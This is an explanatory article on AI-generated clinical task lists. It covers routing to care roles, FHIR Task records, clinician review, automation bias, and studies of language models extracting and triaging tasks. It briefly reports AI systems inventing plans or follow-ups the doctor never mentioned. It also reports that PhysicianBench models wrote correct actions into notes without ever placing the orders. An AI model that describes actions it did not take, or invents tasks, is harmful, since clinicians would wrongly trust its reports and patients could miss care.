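# Human oversight of AI-generated clinical task lists: assigning tasks to care roles, clinician review and automation bias

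## What an AI-generated clinical task list is and who is meant to check it

An AI-generated clinical task list is a set of actions for a patient's care that software proposes based on records, messages or speech. Typical entries are "repeat the blood test in a week", "lower the tablet dose" and "book the heart clinic". Many of the newer tools rely on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Usually a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or clerk looks at each entry and approves, changes or rejects it before it affects the patient.

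Some of this software is already on the market. In February 2026 Epic, a large American maker of electronic health records, released a feature that listens to a visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues orders from the conversation. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting* describes another function, which picks out important findings in radiology reports so that primary care doctors and care coordinators can follow them up. Other tools are still plans, such as the checklist proposed in the University of California, San Francisco's *Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Demonstration Projects 2025* (2025), which would track what has to happen after a patient leaves hospital.

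The software also sometimes makes things up. KFF Health News gives the example of an AI-written note that includes a plan to refer the patient to a neurologist, or to see the patient again in two weeks, when the doctor may never have mentioned either. Daniel Yang, a vice president at the health system Kaiser Permanente, told the outlet that such inventions are "quite rare" there, and that physicians review the notes because the technology isn't perfect. Review matters even more for a task list than for a note, because a clerk may book an invented appointment if the reviewer misses it.

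### Tasks, care roles and the places where tasks wait

A ten-minute doctor's appointment may leave a blood sample for a nurse to take, a prescription for a pharmacist to check, a referral for a clerk to send and a result that somebody has to read days later. Each of these tasks belongs to a care role, the kind of worker meant to do it. A role's scope of practice is what the law and the profession allow it to do. This varies from place to place, so a nurse in one clinic may change a dose that a nurse elsewhere must pass to a doctor.

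Within those limits, a clinic has plenty of freedom but doesn't always use it. According to the American Medical Association's *Responding to patient portal messages*, no US federal regulation restricts replies to physicians when patients send messages through a clinic's website, and clerical or clinical staff are often the best people to reply. The association also notes that some organisations still send every message to a physician.

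Electronic records carry tasks in a few standard forms. An inbox works much like email, but it may belong to a team, so that any member can open an item and deal with it. Once an authorised clinician signs an order, the laboratory runs the test or the pharmacy dispenses the drug. A pended order is prepared in the record but has no effect until it is signed. A reminder is a message set to appear on a later date. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) recommends reminders for keeping track of current and future tasks.

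Oracle's *Create a New Follow-Up Item from an Open Inbox Item*, a help page for another widely used record system, describes a simple process. The user picks the recipients and can narrow the search to physicians, teams or members of the patient's own care team. The user then sets the dates when the item will appear and when it is due, adds a subject and a message, and can mark the item as high priority. Assigning a task or message to a care role, a shared team inbox or a named person is called routing. The steps on the page don't include a check that the recipient may lawfully carry out the request, so whoever or whatever does the routing has to make sure of this.

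### How tasks get lost

*Improving Job Completion in Acute Medical*, an account of a project on a hospital's acute medical unit, starts with an incident involving a short-term catheter, a thin tube in a patient's blood vessel. The doctors and nurses each assumed the other group would remove it, and the patient got an infection. The staff already had the medical knowledge to prevent this, but the ward's standard template put everything under one heading, "Plan", and left them to work out who would do what. The project responded with a template that had separate headings for doctors, nurses and the wider team.

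Doctors and nurses on a ward see each other in person, but once the patient goes home, the work moves between people who may never speak. For example, a hospital doctor orders a test on Monday and goes off duty, and the result arrives on Thursday, after the patient has left. The AMA advises that most results should go only to the clinician who ordered the test, because a primary care doctor would need to search the chart at length to make sense of them. That rule is sensible while the ordering doctor is still responsible for the patient, but it is harder to apply after discharge, when the clinician who has taken over doesn't know the context. Staff also change jobs, and AMIA recommends that organisations find and reroute messages still going to people who have left. The US government's *SAFER Guides*, a set of recommended safety practices for electronic records, include one guide on following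 up test results and another on communication among clinicians, including at discharge and referral.

Discharge notes, in which the hospital hands the patient back, add another difficulty because their action items are scattered among many sentences that call for no action. For *CLIP* (Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2021), four physicians and a resident (a doctor in specialist training) marked the action items in 718 discharge notes from intensive care patients at one American hospital. The paper defines an action item as a statement that directs the reader, explicitly or implicitly, to do something as a result of the hospital stay. Of the 107,494 sentences in the notes, 12,079 contained an action item, or about 17 in an average note of 150 sentences. When a note has a follow-up section, it usually addresses the patient, not the primary care doctor.

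The annotators sorted the tasks into appointments, laboratory tests, procedures, medications, imaging, instructions for the patient and a small group of others. They didn't count "See your endocrinologist as needed" as a task, because it changes nothing, and they left out drugs that the hospital had simply added. They did count instructions to pause a drug and restart it later. Instructions for the patient were the most common type. The patient has to remember, for example, not to drive until the next visit, and the primary care doctor has to make sure that the patient understands and follows the instruction. Imaging was among the rarest types, at 0.18 per cent of the sentences in the set's training portion, so a request for a repeat scan is easy to miss. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (2026) tests language models on finding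 and sorting the tasks in these same notes.

### Decision support and human oversight

Hospitals have had clinical decision support software for decades. It gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient at the moment of a decision, such as a warning that two drugs interact. A task list goes further by assigning work to someone. The physicians and nurses interviewed in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* drew a similar distinction, unprompted, between a tool that one consults and a system that starts and coordinates the next steps itself. A clinician can dismiss a mistaken warning with no further action, but a mistaken task stays in somebody's inbox until somebody deletes it or does it.

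Human oversight means that people with the right knowledge and authority watch what the software produces and can correct or stop it. In the common form, called "human in the loop", nothing goes ahead until a person agrees. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician here as "the final filter" and notes that the arrangement depends on people being effective and consistent reviewers, which they aren't always. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that writes up consultations, argues that making a clinician formally responsible for the output doesn't make the oversight effective. The job is awkward because the clinician must answer for text they didn't write and notice what is missing from it.

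### An invented patient

Joan Pritchard, an invented patient, is 78 and has heart failure (her heart pumps too weakly, so fluid collects in her legs and lungs) and weakened kidneys. She went into hospital short of breath. The doctors raised the dose of her diuretic, which makes the body shed fluid, and stopped her warfarin, which helps prevent blood clots and requires regular clotting tests. A chest scan also showed a small nodule in one lung, and the radiologist advised a follow-up scan. She is now at home, and her clinic's software has proposed four tasks based on her discharge letter and chart.

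| Task | On the list? | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat potassium and creatinine in one week | Yes | Right |
| Book a cardiology appointment | Yes | Right |
| Adjust the diuretic dose | Yes, in a nurse inbox | Right task, but the nurses on that inbox cannot prescribe |
| Check clotting for warfarin | Yes | Wrong: the hospital stopped the warfarin |
| Arrange the follow-up scan of the lung nodule | No | Missing |

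The blood test matters because a diuretic can upset creatinine and potassium levels. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, and potassium that is too high or too low can disturb the heartbeat. The dose needs attention because fluid returns if it is too low, and the kidneys can be harmed if it is too high. The clotting test would do Mrs Pritchard little direct harm, but she would have to travel for a blood draw, and a colleague who sees the order may conclude that she still takes warfarin. The nodule is probably harmless, but it could be an early cancer, and her doctors would need a scan to find out.

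### The path of a task

A task goes through generation, routing, authority, review and action. Mrs Pritchard's list went wrong at generation and routing, before anyone had looked at it.

Generation means writing the list. The clotting test is a false entry, and the absent scan is a missing task, a needed action that the AI left off the list. A reviewer can see the clotting test on the screen and question it, but will notice the missing scan only by going back to the records or by already knowing about the nodule.

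Routing assigns each task to a recipient. The diuretic task is clinically sound but went to a nurse instead of a prescriber. The nurse who opens it may forward it to a prescriber within a minute, or may assume that a doctor has a copy, which would repeat the problem in the catheter example.

Authority determines how far the software may take a task by itself and who may approve the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that drafting orders for a clinician to approve and placing them outright are different levels of agency. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends that each institution break its work into separate units and decide, for each, who may act on the AI's output, who must supervise and when a second person must check it. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* describes a scheme that comes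 close to Mrs Pritchard's case. Software could flag a missing appointment without approval, a clinician would have to confirm a suggestion to check kidney function, and dose changes would stay under human control. In her clinic, the blood test might therefore wait as a pended order while the cardiology request went straight to the schedulers.

In clinician review, a clinician checks an individual proposed task before anyone acts on it. Review is much quicker with provenance, a link from the proposed task to the sentence or data it was drawn from. Suppose the clotting test links to a medication list that predates the admission. A reviewer who follows the link and then reads the discharge letter will see the conflict at once, but one with forty other items waiting may not follow it, and may approve the test because it looks like something a patient on warfarin needs. Automation bias is the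 tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own judgement, and AHRQ associates it particularly with time pressure and heavy workload.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as when the reviewer approves Mrs Pritchard's clotting test. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt it, as when the doctor who would normally have ordered the lung scan doesn't order it because it isn't on the list. The omission error is the doctor's and is distinct from the software's failure to list the scan, since a doctor who reads the radiology report herself can still order the scan. Automation bias can be measured through over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong and is calculated as the share of wrong outputs accepted. A reviewer who sees twenty wrong tasks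 and approves five has an over-reliance rate of 25 per cent, regardless of how many correct tasks she approves.

Action means carrying out the task, and it often leads to another one. Mrs Pritchard doesn't benefit from the potassium test until somebody reads the result and decides whether anything needs to change. Clinics don't have to follow this order. One doctor might review the whole list before any task reaches an inbox, and would have a fair chance of noticing that the diuretic task was about to go to people who couldn't prescribe it.

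### Checking a task and testing a system

Confusingly, many sources use "validation" to mean checking a single task, while many others use it to mean testing a whole product. A doctor who "validates" Mrs Pritchard's blood test is checking one proposal for one patient, which is more clearly called clinician review. System validation means testing the whole system, including its reviewers, to show that it is fit for use in a given place. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of AI in conversations about surgery and consent, covers the two under separate headings. It calls for testing that matches the risk under evidence and validation, and for the institution to define who reviews which outputs, and when, under human oversight.

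Neither of these jobs can replace the other. Software that passed every test last spring can still propose a clotting test for a patient who no longer takes warfarin, and only somebody looking at that patient's list will stop it. A doctor who strikes out the clotting test has protected Mrs Pritchard but learned next to nothing about how often the software makes this mistake. To measure that, a hospital might run the system in silent mode, on live data but without showing its output to staff or letting it affect care, and compare the lists with what each patient needed. Silent mode leaves out the reviewers, so it can only be part of system validation. The comparison would also reveal the lung nodule if the people making it used the full record and not the list.

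## How AI turns records and conversations into proposed tasks

Only a few sentences in a discharge letter like Mrs Pritchard's call for action. To turn the letter into a task list, the software has to find those sentences, decide whether each action is still open, fill in the details, merge repeats and put the urgent items first. A developer can have a language model do all of this in one step or split the work into several. Splitting takes more effort, but it makes it much easier to see why a task came out wrong.

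### From a sentence to a task

Some sentences are easy to classify on their own. "Please repeat potassium and creatinine in one week" calls for action, while "Discharged on atorvastatin 40 mg daily" doesn't, because the patient is just continuing a drug. Other sentences depend on context. Whether a list of drugs should be stopped or continued may be clear only from its heading, so software usually processes a sentence together with its neighbours. The best models that Mullenbach and colleagues trained on the CLIP notes used two sentences on either side. The language models in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* processed 15 sentences at a time, and they sometimes missed medication tasks when a heading fell in one batch and its list in the next.

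The software then has to decide whether the action is still open. A discharge letter describes a hospital stay, so much of what it mentions is already over, and a later entry in the chart may have cancelled or completed the rest. The software made its mistake about Mrs Pritchard's clotting test at this step, because it relied on the old medication list instead of the letter. The tense of a sentence doesn't reliably show whether an action is finished. For example, one note in CLIP reads "Warfarin anticoagulation was initiated with a goal INR between 1.5–2.5" (INR measures how slowly blood clots). This is in the past tense, but someone has to keep testing that patient's blood. According to the *Systematic Evaluation*, language models often skip sentences like this one.

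An open action needs a structured record, so that other software can sort it, send it and set a reminder. Suppose Mrs Pritchard left hospital on Monday 9 March 2026. The record for her blood test might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Repeat potassium and creatinine |
| Type | Laboratory test |
| Reason | Diuretic dose raised; weakened kidneys |
| Time phrase in the letter | "in one week" |
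| Count from | 9 March 2026, the day of discharge |
| Due date | 16 March 2026 (9 March plus 7 days) |
| Source | Discharge letter, sentence 112 |
| Status | Open: no later result in the chart |

The due date is correct only if the software counts from the right day. If the letter reached the clinic on Thursday 12 March and the software counted from then, the test would fall on 19 March, three days late. Keeping the original phrase next to the date lets a reviewer spot this error, and the source field also helps.

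The same blood test may also appear in the letter's summary, its follow-up section and the instructions for the patient. Unless the software merges the three entries, Mrs Pritchard may get three appointments for one blood draw. The software also has to compare dates as well as actions so that it doesn't merge separate tasks. A potassium test after a week and another after a month are two tasks, even if the letter describes them in the same words.

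Ranking tasks is difficult because the one due soonest isn't always the most important. A scan of the lung nodule in three months would be at the bottom of a list sorted by date, where people are most likely to forget it. CLIP, the *Systematic Evaluation* and the two studies of dates and consultations described below don't score systems on urgency, so they don't show how well software ranks tasks.

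### How to read the scores

Precision is the share of proposed tasks that are right. Recall is the share of needed tasks that the software found. Most of the studies combine the two into a single number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The software proposed four tasks for Mrs Pritchard, and three were clinically right, so its precision was 0.75. She needed four tasks, and the software found three of them, so its recall was also 0.75, as was its F1 score. A perfect list would score 1 on all three measures.

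F1 gives the needless clotting test and the missing lung scan the same weight, which no doctor would do. Recall is therefore worth looking at separately. Plain accuracy is even less helpful because about 89 per cent of the sentences in CLIP's test notes require no action, so a program that never proposed anything would be about 89 per cent accurate.

### Finding tasks in discharge notes

When Mullenbach and colleagues released CLIP in 2021, with its seven types of action item, the natural choice was BERT, a small language model that researchers train to classify text. They used 518 notes for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for the final test. Their best version reached an F1 of 0.866 at deciding whether a sentence contained any action item, compared with 0.783 for a simple method based on word counts. The BERT score was not far below the F1 of 0.930 for agreement between two physicians who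 labelled the same 13 notes.

Naming the type of action was harder. The same classifier scored 0.887 on appointments and 0.745 on laboratory tests, but only 0.668 on medications and 0.566 on imaging, which is rare in the training notes. The researchers also examined the action items that a closely related classifier had missed, because missed items are the most serious errors. Some misses seemed to be caused by jargon and abbreviations, even common ones such as "pcp" for primary care provider. Others involved conditions or sequences of events, such as an instruction to return to the usual insulin dosing "after completing your prednisone".

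The *Systematic Evaluation*, from May 2026, ran five general or medical language models on the same 100 test notes. The models had no training on CLIP's labels, only instructions and examples in the prompt. They first identified the sentences that called for action, then assigned each of those one or more of the seven types.

| Model | F1, any action | F1, average over the seven types |
|---|---|---|
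| BERT, trained on CLIP | 0.866 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.813 | 0.570 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.801 | 0.548 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.735 | 0.541 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.661 | 0.446 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.459 | 0.385 |

On the like-for-like measure in the table, BERT, the trained classifier, is ahead of GPT-5.2 at both steps. The paper concludes that modern language models beat BERT at the first step because it compares GPT-5.2's 0.895 with BERT's 0.668. BERT's score is an average over the seven types of action, while GPT-5.2's is an average over only two classes, sentences with an action and sentences without one. The class without an action is very large and easy to identify, which raises GPT-5.2's average.

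In an average test note, GPT-5.2 missed about four of the 18 or so action sentences (recall 0.785) and flagged two or three sentences that the annotators had not (precision 0.844). Its recall on imaging was only 0.51, so it either missed about half of the imaging sentences or filed them under another type. Mrs Pritchard's lung scan could therefore be left off the list, although a misfiled scan would still appear on it. No model was best at everything. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was weaker overall but found 67 per cent of the medication sentences, against 39 per cent for GPT-5.2.

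Both models have successors, so the scores are a better guide to which tasks are difficult than to how well the best current model would do.

### Getting the date right

Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, asked whether a language model should calculate when follow-up actions are due. In their system, a trained BERT-type model marks the actions and time phrases in a note and links each action to its phrase. Fixed rules then convert the phrase into a number of days, so "tomorrow" becomes 1, "in N weeks" becomes 7N and "in N months" becomes 30N. They compared this system with two older language models that wrote out the actions and dates directly: GPT-4o-mini, which they only prompted, and LLaMA-3 8B, which they trained on the same notes as their own system.

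Both language models identified the action well, with F1 scores of 0.963 and 0.992 on 259 test notes. When the date also had to be right, their scores fell to 0.528 and 0.510, while the system with fixed rules scored 0.997. That system still scored 0.986 on another 259 notes whose actions had not appeared in its training.

Some of the wrong dates were absurd. GPT-4o-mini converted "in approximately two months" to a date 304 days before the visit. A reviewer would probably notice that error, but might well accept LLaMA-3's reading of "ten mos" as 182 days, which would bring a patient back about four months early.

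The gap between the systems would probably be smaller in a clinic. GPT-4o-mini wrote the notes from structured outlines, and the answer key counts a month as exactly 30 days, as the rules do. A model that counted two calendar months from 9 March would give 9 May, which is 61 days away instead of 60, and would get no credit. This can't explain the whole gap, because on the first set of notes the two language models' dates were off by more than three weeks on average. But the researchers expect that a language model with a calculator would make up most of the difference.

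A bigger limitation is that none of the system's 28 kinds of action is a medication change. It could have dated Mrs Pritchard's blood test perfectly but would have had no category for her diuretic. When Laufer and colleagues looked at 20 real transcribed notes, only 19 of the 48 follow-up items fitted their scheme, and a quarter of the items were adjustments to a drug dose.

### Extracting orders from a consultation

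A conversation is messier than a letter because people interrupt each other, and the doctor may change her mind halfway through and often uses plain words for the patient's sake. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run by researchers at Microsoft, to extract medical orders from such conversations. The test set had 100 conversations containing 255 orders for medications, laboratory tests, imaging or follow-up. Some of the conversations came from mock consultations and others from a collection that experts had put together to resemble real ones. For each order, a system had to give a description, type, reason and provenance, meaning the numbered turns in the conversation that support the order.

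Six teams appear in the final ranking. The winner used GPT-4 with very detailed instructions and a forced output format. It scored 81.8 out of 100 on matching, an F1 that counts omitted and fabricated orders without grading their content. The content scores were lower:

| Part of the order | Winner's score |
|---|---|
| Type | 81.5 |
| Description | 66.8 |
| Provenance | 63.0 |
| Reason | 29.5 |

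The average of these four was 60.2, and a team using Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 60.1 and a better score for reasons, 41.3. The marking explains only part of the low scores for reasons. Doctors scatter their reasons across a conversation, and the annotators left the reason field empty for about a fifth of the orders. The scoring also compares words, so a system that writes "fluid on the lungs" where the answer key has "heart failure" gets no credit.

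Karim and Uzuner (2025), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, examined the errors of their own entry, a Llama 4 model that came fifth. In one case, the model wrote "complete blood work" when the doctor wanted a white blood cell count in two to three weeks. In another, it turned "two to three weeks" into a follow-up visit and omitted the blood test. It also generated an "email follow-up in one month" for a patient whose doctor had ordered only medications, and it sometimes split one order into several. On the test conversations, 13.3 per cent of its orders lacked a reason and 10.8 per cent lacked provenance.

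Based on the percentages Karim and Uzuner report, the model produced about 425 orders, while the answer key had 255. The model missed some real orders, but even if it had found them all, a reviewer would have had to reject or merge about 170 entries.

### Work that takes many steps

All of these studies give the software one document. In Mrs Pritchard's clinic, it would also have to search the chart, detect that the letter contradicts the old medication list and prepare the blood test as an order. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on such work. They adapted 100 tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and loaded altered versions of real patient records into a working record system. Physicians checked every task before it went into the test. The model has to find and interpret information, create orders and write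 a note, and a typical task takes 27 requests to the record system.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models in *PhysicianBench*, completing 46.3 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7 per cent. GPT-5.5 completed only 28 per cent of the tasks on all three of its attempts. The same two models held the top two places on Liu and colleagues' leaderboard in June 2026, and a later version of the paper's abstract lists 13 models but gives the same best score. These figures don't cover the stronger models that developers have released since then.

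Tasks have between six and seven checkpoints on average, and a model completes a task only if it passes all of them. A model that passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 89 per cent would complete only about 46 per cent of the tasks, so a model can score 46 per cent even when most of its work is good.

About half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning. Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more closely and found that both usually addressed the right clinical issue but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They did not often reach wrong conclusions, but Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the chart, for example by stating that a patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine when the record showed otherwise.

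They found that when a model failed to carry out an action, it had usually written the correct action in its note but never created the order. A doctor who read such a note would reasonably think the order had been placed.

Single steps are much easier. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a much older model, scored 69.67 per cent on MedAgentBench. This earlier test consists mostly of jobs such as looking up one result or placing one order. A clinic that has seen software place single orders reliably still doesn't know whether the software can handle a whole discharge.

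### Harm from actions left out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried to measure which errors could hurt a patient, which an error count alone doesn't show. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and specialists rated how much good or harm each would do. A system can therefore lose marks for recommending a harmful action or for leaving out a needed one.

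The current results cover 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

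These are experts' judgments of what could happen if somebody followed the advice exactly, not injuries to patients. The systems were also advising on a case, which differs from copying tasks out of a letter. But nearly all of them had lower recall than precision, as GPT-5.2 did on the discharge notes. Low recall is more dangerous in a task list because the reviewer sees only what is on it. Asking for more complete answers helped the general language models but made the clinical tools worse, so it isn't a reliable fix.

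Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist physicians, who worked on some cases without AI, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans modestly, but they often left out good suggestions from the AI and scored below leading models working alone. The physicians used a chat window and had to write each suggestion into their plan themselves. An AI-generated task list already includes the suggestions, so physicians might leave out fewer good ones, but the study didn't test that.

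### Six kinds of content error

The mistakes in these studies fall into six groups.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Nothing in the source supports the task | An email follow-up that the doctor never mentioned |
| Outdated | Somebody has already cancelled or completed it | Mrs Pritchard's clotting test |
| Wrong patient or time | The action is real but belongs to another person or date | "Ten mos" read as 182 days |
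| Vague | The task lacks details needed to carry it out | "Complete blood work" for a white cell count |
| Duplicate | One action appears as several tasks | A single order split into separate entries |
| Missing | A needed action isn't on the list | The scan of Mrs Pritchard's lung nodule |

A reviewer can catch an invented task fairly easily by looking for its source and finding none. An outdated task is harder to catch because it has a real source, so the reviewer has to know that something newer overrides it.

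The studies provide little evidence on tasks proposed for the wrong patient, since each test gives the software one patient's file at a time. In a clinic, this error could occur when someone pastes text into the wrong chart, or when a note mentions a relative's illness. Laufer and colleagues put family history into their invented notes to try to cause such errors, but they don't report how often it did.

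Scores can also fail to separate different types of error. If the software finds the right action but gives it the wrong date, a measure that requires both to be correct will count one false task and one missed task, even though a reviewer could fix the entry by changing the date.

### Why clinicians disagree about what counts as a task

The MEDIQA-OE overview includes a conversation in which the doctor tells a patient with reflux, "let's continue with omeprazole". The answer key leaves this out because the doctor didn't explicitly renew an old prescription. A doctor who knows that the patient is about to run out of tablets could reasonably count it as a task. It can also be unclear whether to count monitoring that a letter implies but doesn't request, or advice that depends on how the patient feels next week.

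Researchers deal with this by writing rules and training annotators to follow them. They then measure agreement, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches and equals 1 when two people agree completely. Mullenbach and colleagues report a kappa of 0.925 between two physicians who had done several rounds of practice, but this covers only whether a sentence contained any action. Corbeil and colleagues report an agreement of 0.768 for complete orders from conversations. Doctors in an ordinary clinic, without shared rules, would probably agree less than either group.

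The labelling rules affect which sentences count as correct answers. CLIP automatically labels every sentence in certain sections as an instruction for the patient, whatever else it may be. The *Systematic Evaluation* found a note in which annotators labelled two antibiotics on the discharge list as medication tasks, but not aspirin or oxycodone. They also labelled a sentence about antibiotic changes that had already taken place in hospital, so a distinction between short courses and long-term drugs may not fully explain their choices.

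A classifier trained on such labels can learn the annotators' habits, including the odd ones, but a language model working from a prompt cannot. Some of BERT's lead over GPT-5.2 may therefore come from learning these conventions rather than from interpreting the notes more accurately. The *Systematic Evaluation* plausibly argues that its scores may understate what the language models understand, but it gives examples without counting how many errors this explains.

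In one of those examples, a discharge note tells the patient to stop taking Lasix, a diuretic. The language models labelled the sentence as both an instruction for the patient and a medication task, and lost marks because the answer key had only the first label. The second label is the useful one for a clinic, because somebody has to take the drug off the patient's medication list. If somebody had done that with Mrs Pritchard's warfarin, there would have been no reason for the software to propose a clotting test.

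## How tasks are assigned to care roles

The diuretic task on Mrs Pritchard's list was clinically right, but the software sent it to nurses who couldn't prescribe. To route a task properly, software has to classify its type and urgency, work out which care roles may do it, choose an inbox or a person, set a deadline and escalate the task if nobody takes it. For the diuretic, the software might identify a dose change that can't wait for the cardiology appointment, exclude staff who can't prescribe, send the task to Mrs Pritchard's own doctor and set a Thursday deadline for the decision. If nobody had opened the task by Wednesday evening, it would go to the duty doctor.

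The closest case that hospitals have measured is the routing of messages that patients send through a clinic's website. Software reads each message and predicts who should deal with it, much as it would with a task. Error rates for messages are only a rough guide to error rates for tasks, because a task already names the action and so should be easier to classify than a rambling message. A misrouted task could easily go unnoticed for longer, though, because a patient whose message was misrouted will often write again or phone, while nobody may be waiting for a reply about a lung scan.

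### Recording who owns a task

HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, publishes FHIR, a common format for exchanging information between record systems. FHIR includes a record called the Task resource, which describes a piece of work that somebody has to do. A simplified version for the diuretic might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Diuretic task |
|---|---|---|
| description | The task in words | Review diuretic dose |
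| for | The patient | Joan Pritchard |
| focus | What the task acts on | Her diuretic prescription |
| requester | Who or what asked for it | The clinic's task-list software |
| performerType | The kind of worker requested | Prescriber |
| owner | Who is responsible for it | Nurse inbox |
| priority | Routine, urgent, asap or stat (immediately) | Urgent |
| restriction.period | When somebody should do it | 9 to 12 March 2026 |
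| status | How far it has got | Ready |

The mistake is visible in the record because performerType and owner don't match. A simple program without AI could compare the two fields and block any task for a prescriber from going to an inbox that no prescriber reads. The clinic would have to keep an accurate list of who reads each inbox and what they are allowed to do.

HL7 makes the owner field optional, so a task can exist without an owner. HL7 describes a task as becoming ready once it has an owner. Documentation from Metriport, a health data company, lists individuals, roles, care teams and organisations among the possible owners. A task assigned to a care team can therefore be "ready" while it sits in a shared inbox that nobody has opened.

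Medplum's *Using Tasks to Manage Workflow*, a guide for software developers, puts a task's due date at the end of the restriction.period field. According to HL7, other programs can search the queue of tasks by type, performer and status, or subscribe to it. A clinic could use this to check every hour for urgent tasks that nobody has started and send them to someone else.

The doNotPerform field in HL7's *task definitions* needs particular care because it turns a task into an instruction not to do something. Suppose the hospital asked Mrs Pritchard's clinic not to restart her warfarin. If the clinic's software ignored the field, her doctor would see a request to restart it.

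### What each role may do

Scope of practice limits which roles can be assigned a task, however accurate the software's predictions are. A classifier trained on old messages learns who handled them, even when someone else should have. If nurses at a clinic have been adjusting diuretic doses without the authority to do so, the classifier will send them more of those requests.

Registered nurses may, within their scope, hand some work to people with less training, such as medical assistants. The nursing profession's "five rights of delegation" are a checklist for deciding when this is safe. The right-hand column shows how they apply to Mrs Pritchard's blood draw.

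| The right... | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Task | Do the law and the clinic allow medical assistants to draw blood? |
| Circumstance | Is Mrs Pritchard well enough for a routine visit? |
| Person | Does this assistant have the training and the skill? |
| Directions and communication | Does the assistant know what to take, by when, and what to report? |
| Supervision and evaluation | Will a nurse be available to help and to check the work? |

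Software can answer questions about the task and the person doing it fairly well from a staff database. It will have more trouble judging the circumstances, because the patient may have become breathless since the hospital wrote its letter. Whether supervision is available depends on who is at work that day.

Delegation also assumes that a nurse makes these judgments and remains accountable for handing over the work. If software sends the blood draw straight to an assistant, no nurse has delegated it. The clinic can have a nurse confirm each assignment, or it can approve narrow rules in advance and name someone accountable for them.

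Standing orders are the usual exception to the rule that a prescriber must decide each case. In a standing order, an authorised clinician gives written permission in advance for other staff to take a specified action for any patient who meets certain conditions. For example, an order might let nurses arrange potassium and creatinine tests a week after any change to a diuretic. Mrs Pritchard's blood test could then go to a nurse without waiting for a doctor's signature.

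Where the law allows, a standing order could even let a heart failure nurse adjust the diuretic within set limits. But the order might well exclude patients with weakened kidneys, such as Mrs Pritchard. The routing software therefore has to check the order's conditions as well as the type of task. If it can't find a recent creatinine result, it should send the task to a prescriber.

### Rules, trained classifiers and language models

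Fixed rules work well for permissions. A rule that only prescribers receive dose changes produces the same result every time, and a manager can read and correct it. Rules for recognising a dose change are much harder to write, because people describe dose changes in so many ways. A developer can still try a list of keywords, or can instead train a classifier on labelled examples or give a language model written instructions.

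Keywords miss any wording their author didn't think of. A classifier handles varied wording better, but people have to label hundreds or thousands of messages to train it, and more when the clinic changes its categories. With a language model, staff can change the categories or add local policy by rewriting the instructions. Vanderbilt Health gives its own triage protocols and care-routing instructions to a language model that helps patients write clearer messages. It is still collecting data on whether this gets patients an answer sooner.

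Examples can make a language model much more accurate. *OPTIC* (Santamaria-Pang, Tuan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to separate administrative messages from clinical ones at Johns Hopkins Medicine. GPT-4 classified 65 per cent of 2,000 messages correctly with instructions alone, 89 per cent with 10 example messages and 99 per cent with 200. Running GPT-4 on more than a million messages a year would have been expensive, so the team used its labels to train BERT, the much smaller model that also did well on discharge notes. BERT's labels matched GPT-4's on 88.85 per cent of the test messages.

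These numbers probably overstate how well the system performs. The three physicians who checked GPT-4 assessed its answers and explanations instead of labelling the messages blind, which makes it easier to agree with a plausible mistake. The team also took its training and validation messages from two groups, possibly administrative and possibly clinical, which it had sorted by who dealt with the messages and how. About 72 per cent of the 405,487 messaging encounters fitted neither group, and these may well include many of the hardest cases. Even on the easier messages, BERT's accuracy exceeded 80 per cent on only 58 of the 81 topics in the test data.

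Urgency is harder to judge. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians independently labelled each message without seeing the software's predictions. Of the 2,000 messages, 165 (8.25 per cent) contained a hazard, such as a worsening mental health problem or a complication of pregnancy. The table shows some of the results.

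| Tool | Hazards caught | Harmless messages correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and pattern rules | 6% | 98% |
| Logistic regression, trained on word frequencies | 97% | 9% |
| XGBoost, trained on a numerical summary of each message | 42% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, instructions only | 32% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, instructions only | 30% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructions only | 2% | more than 99% |

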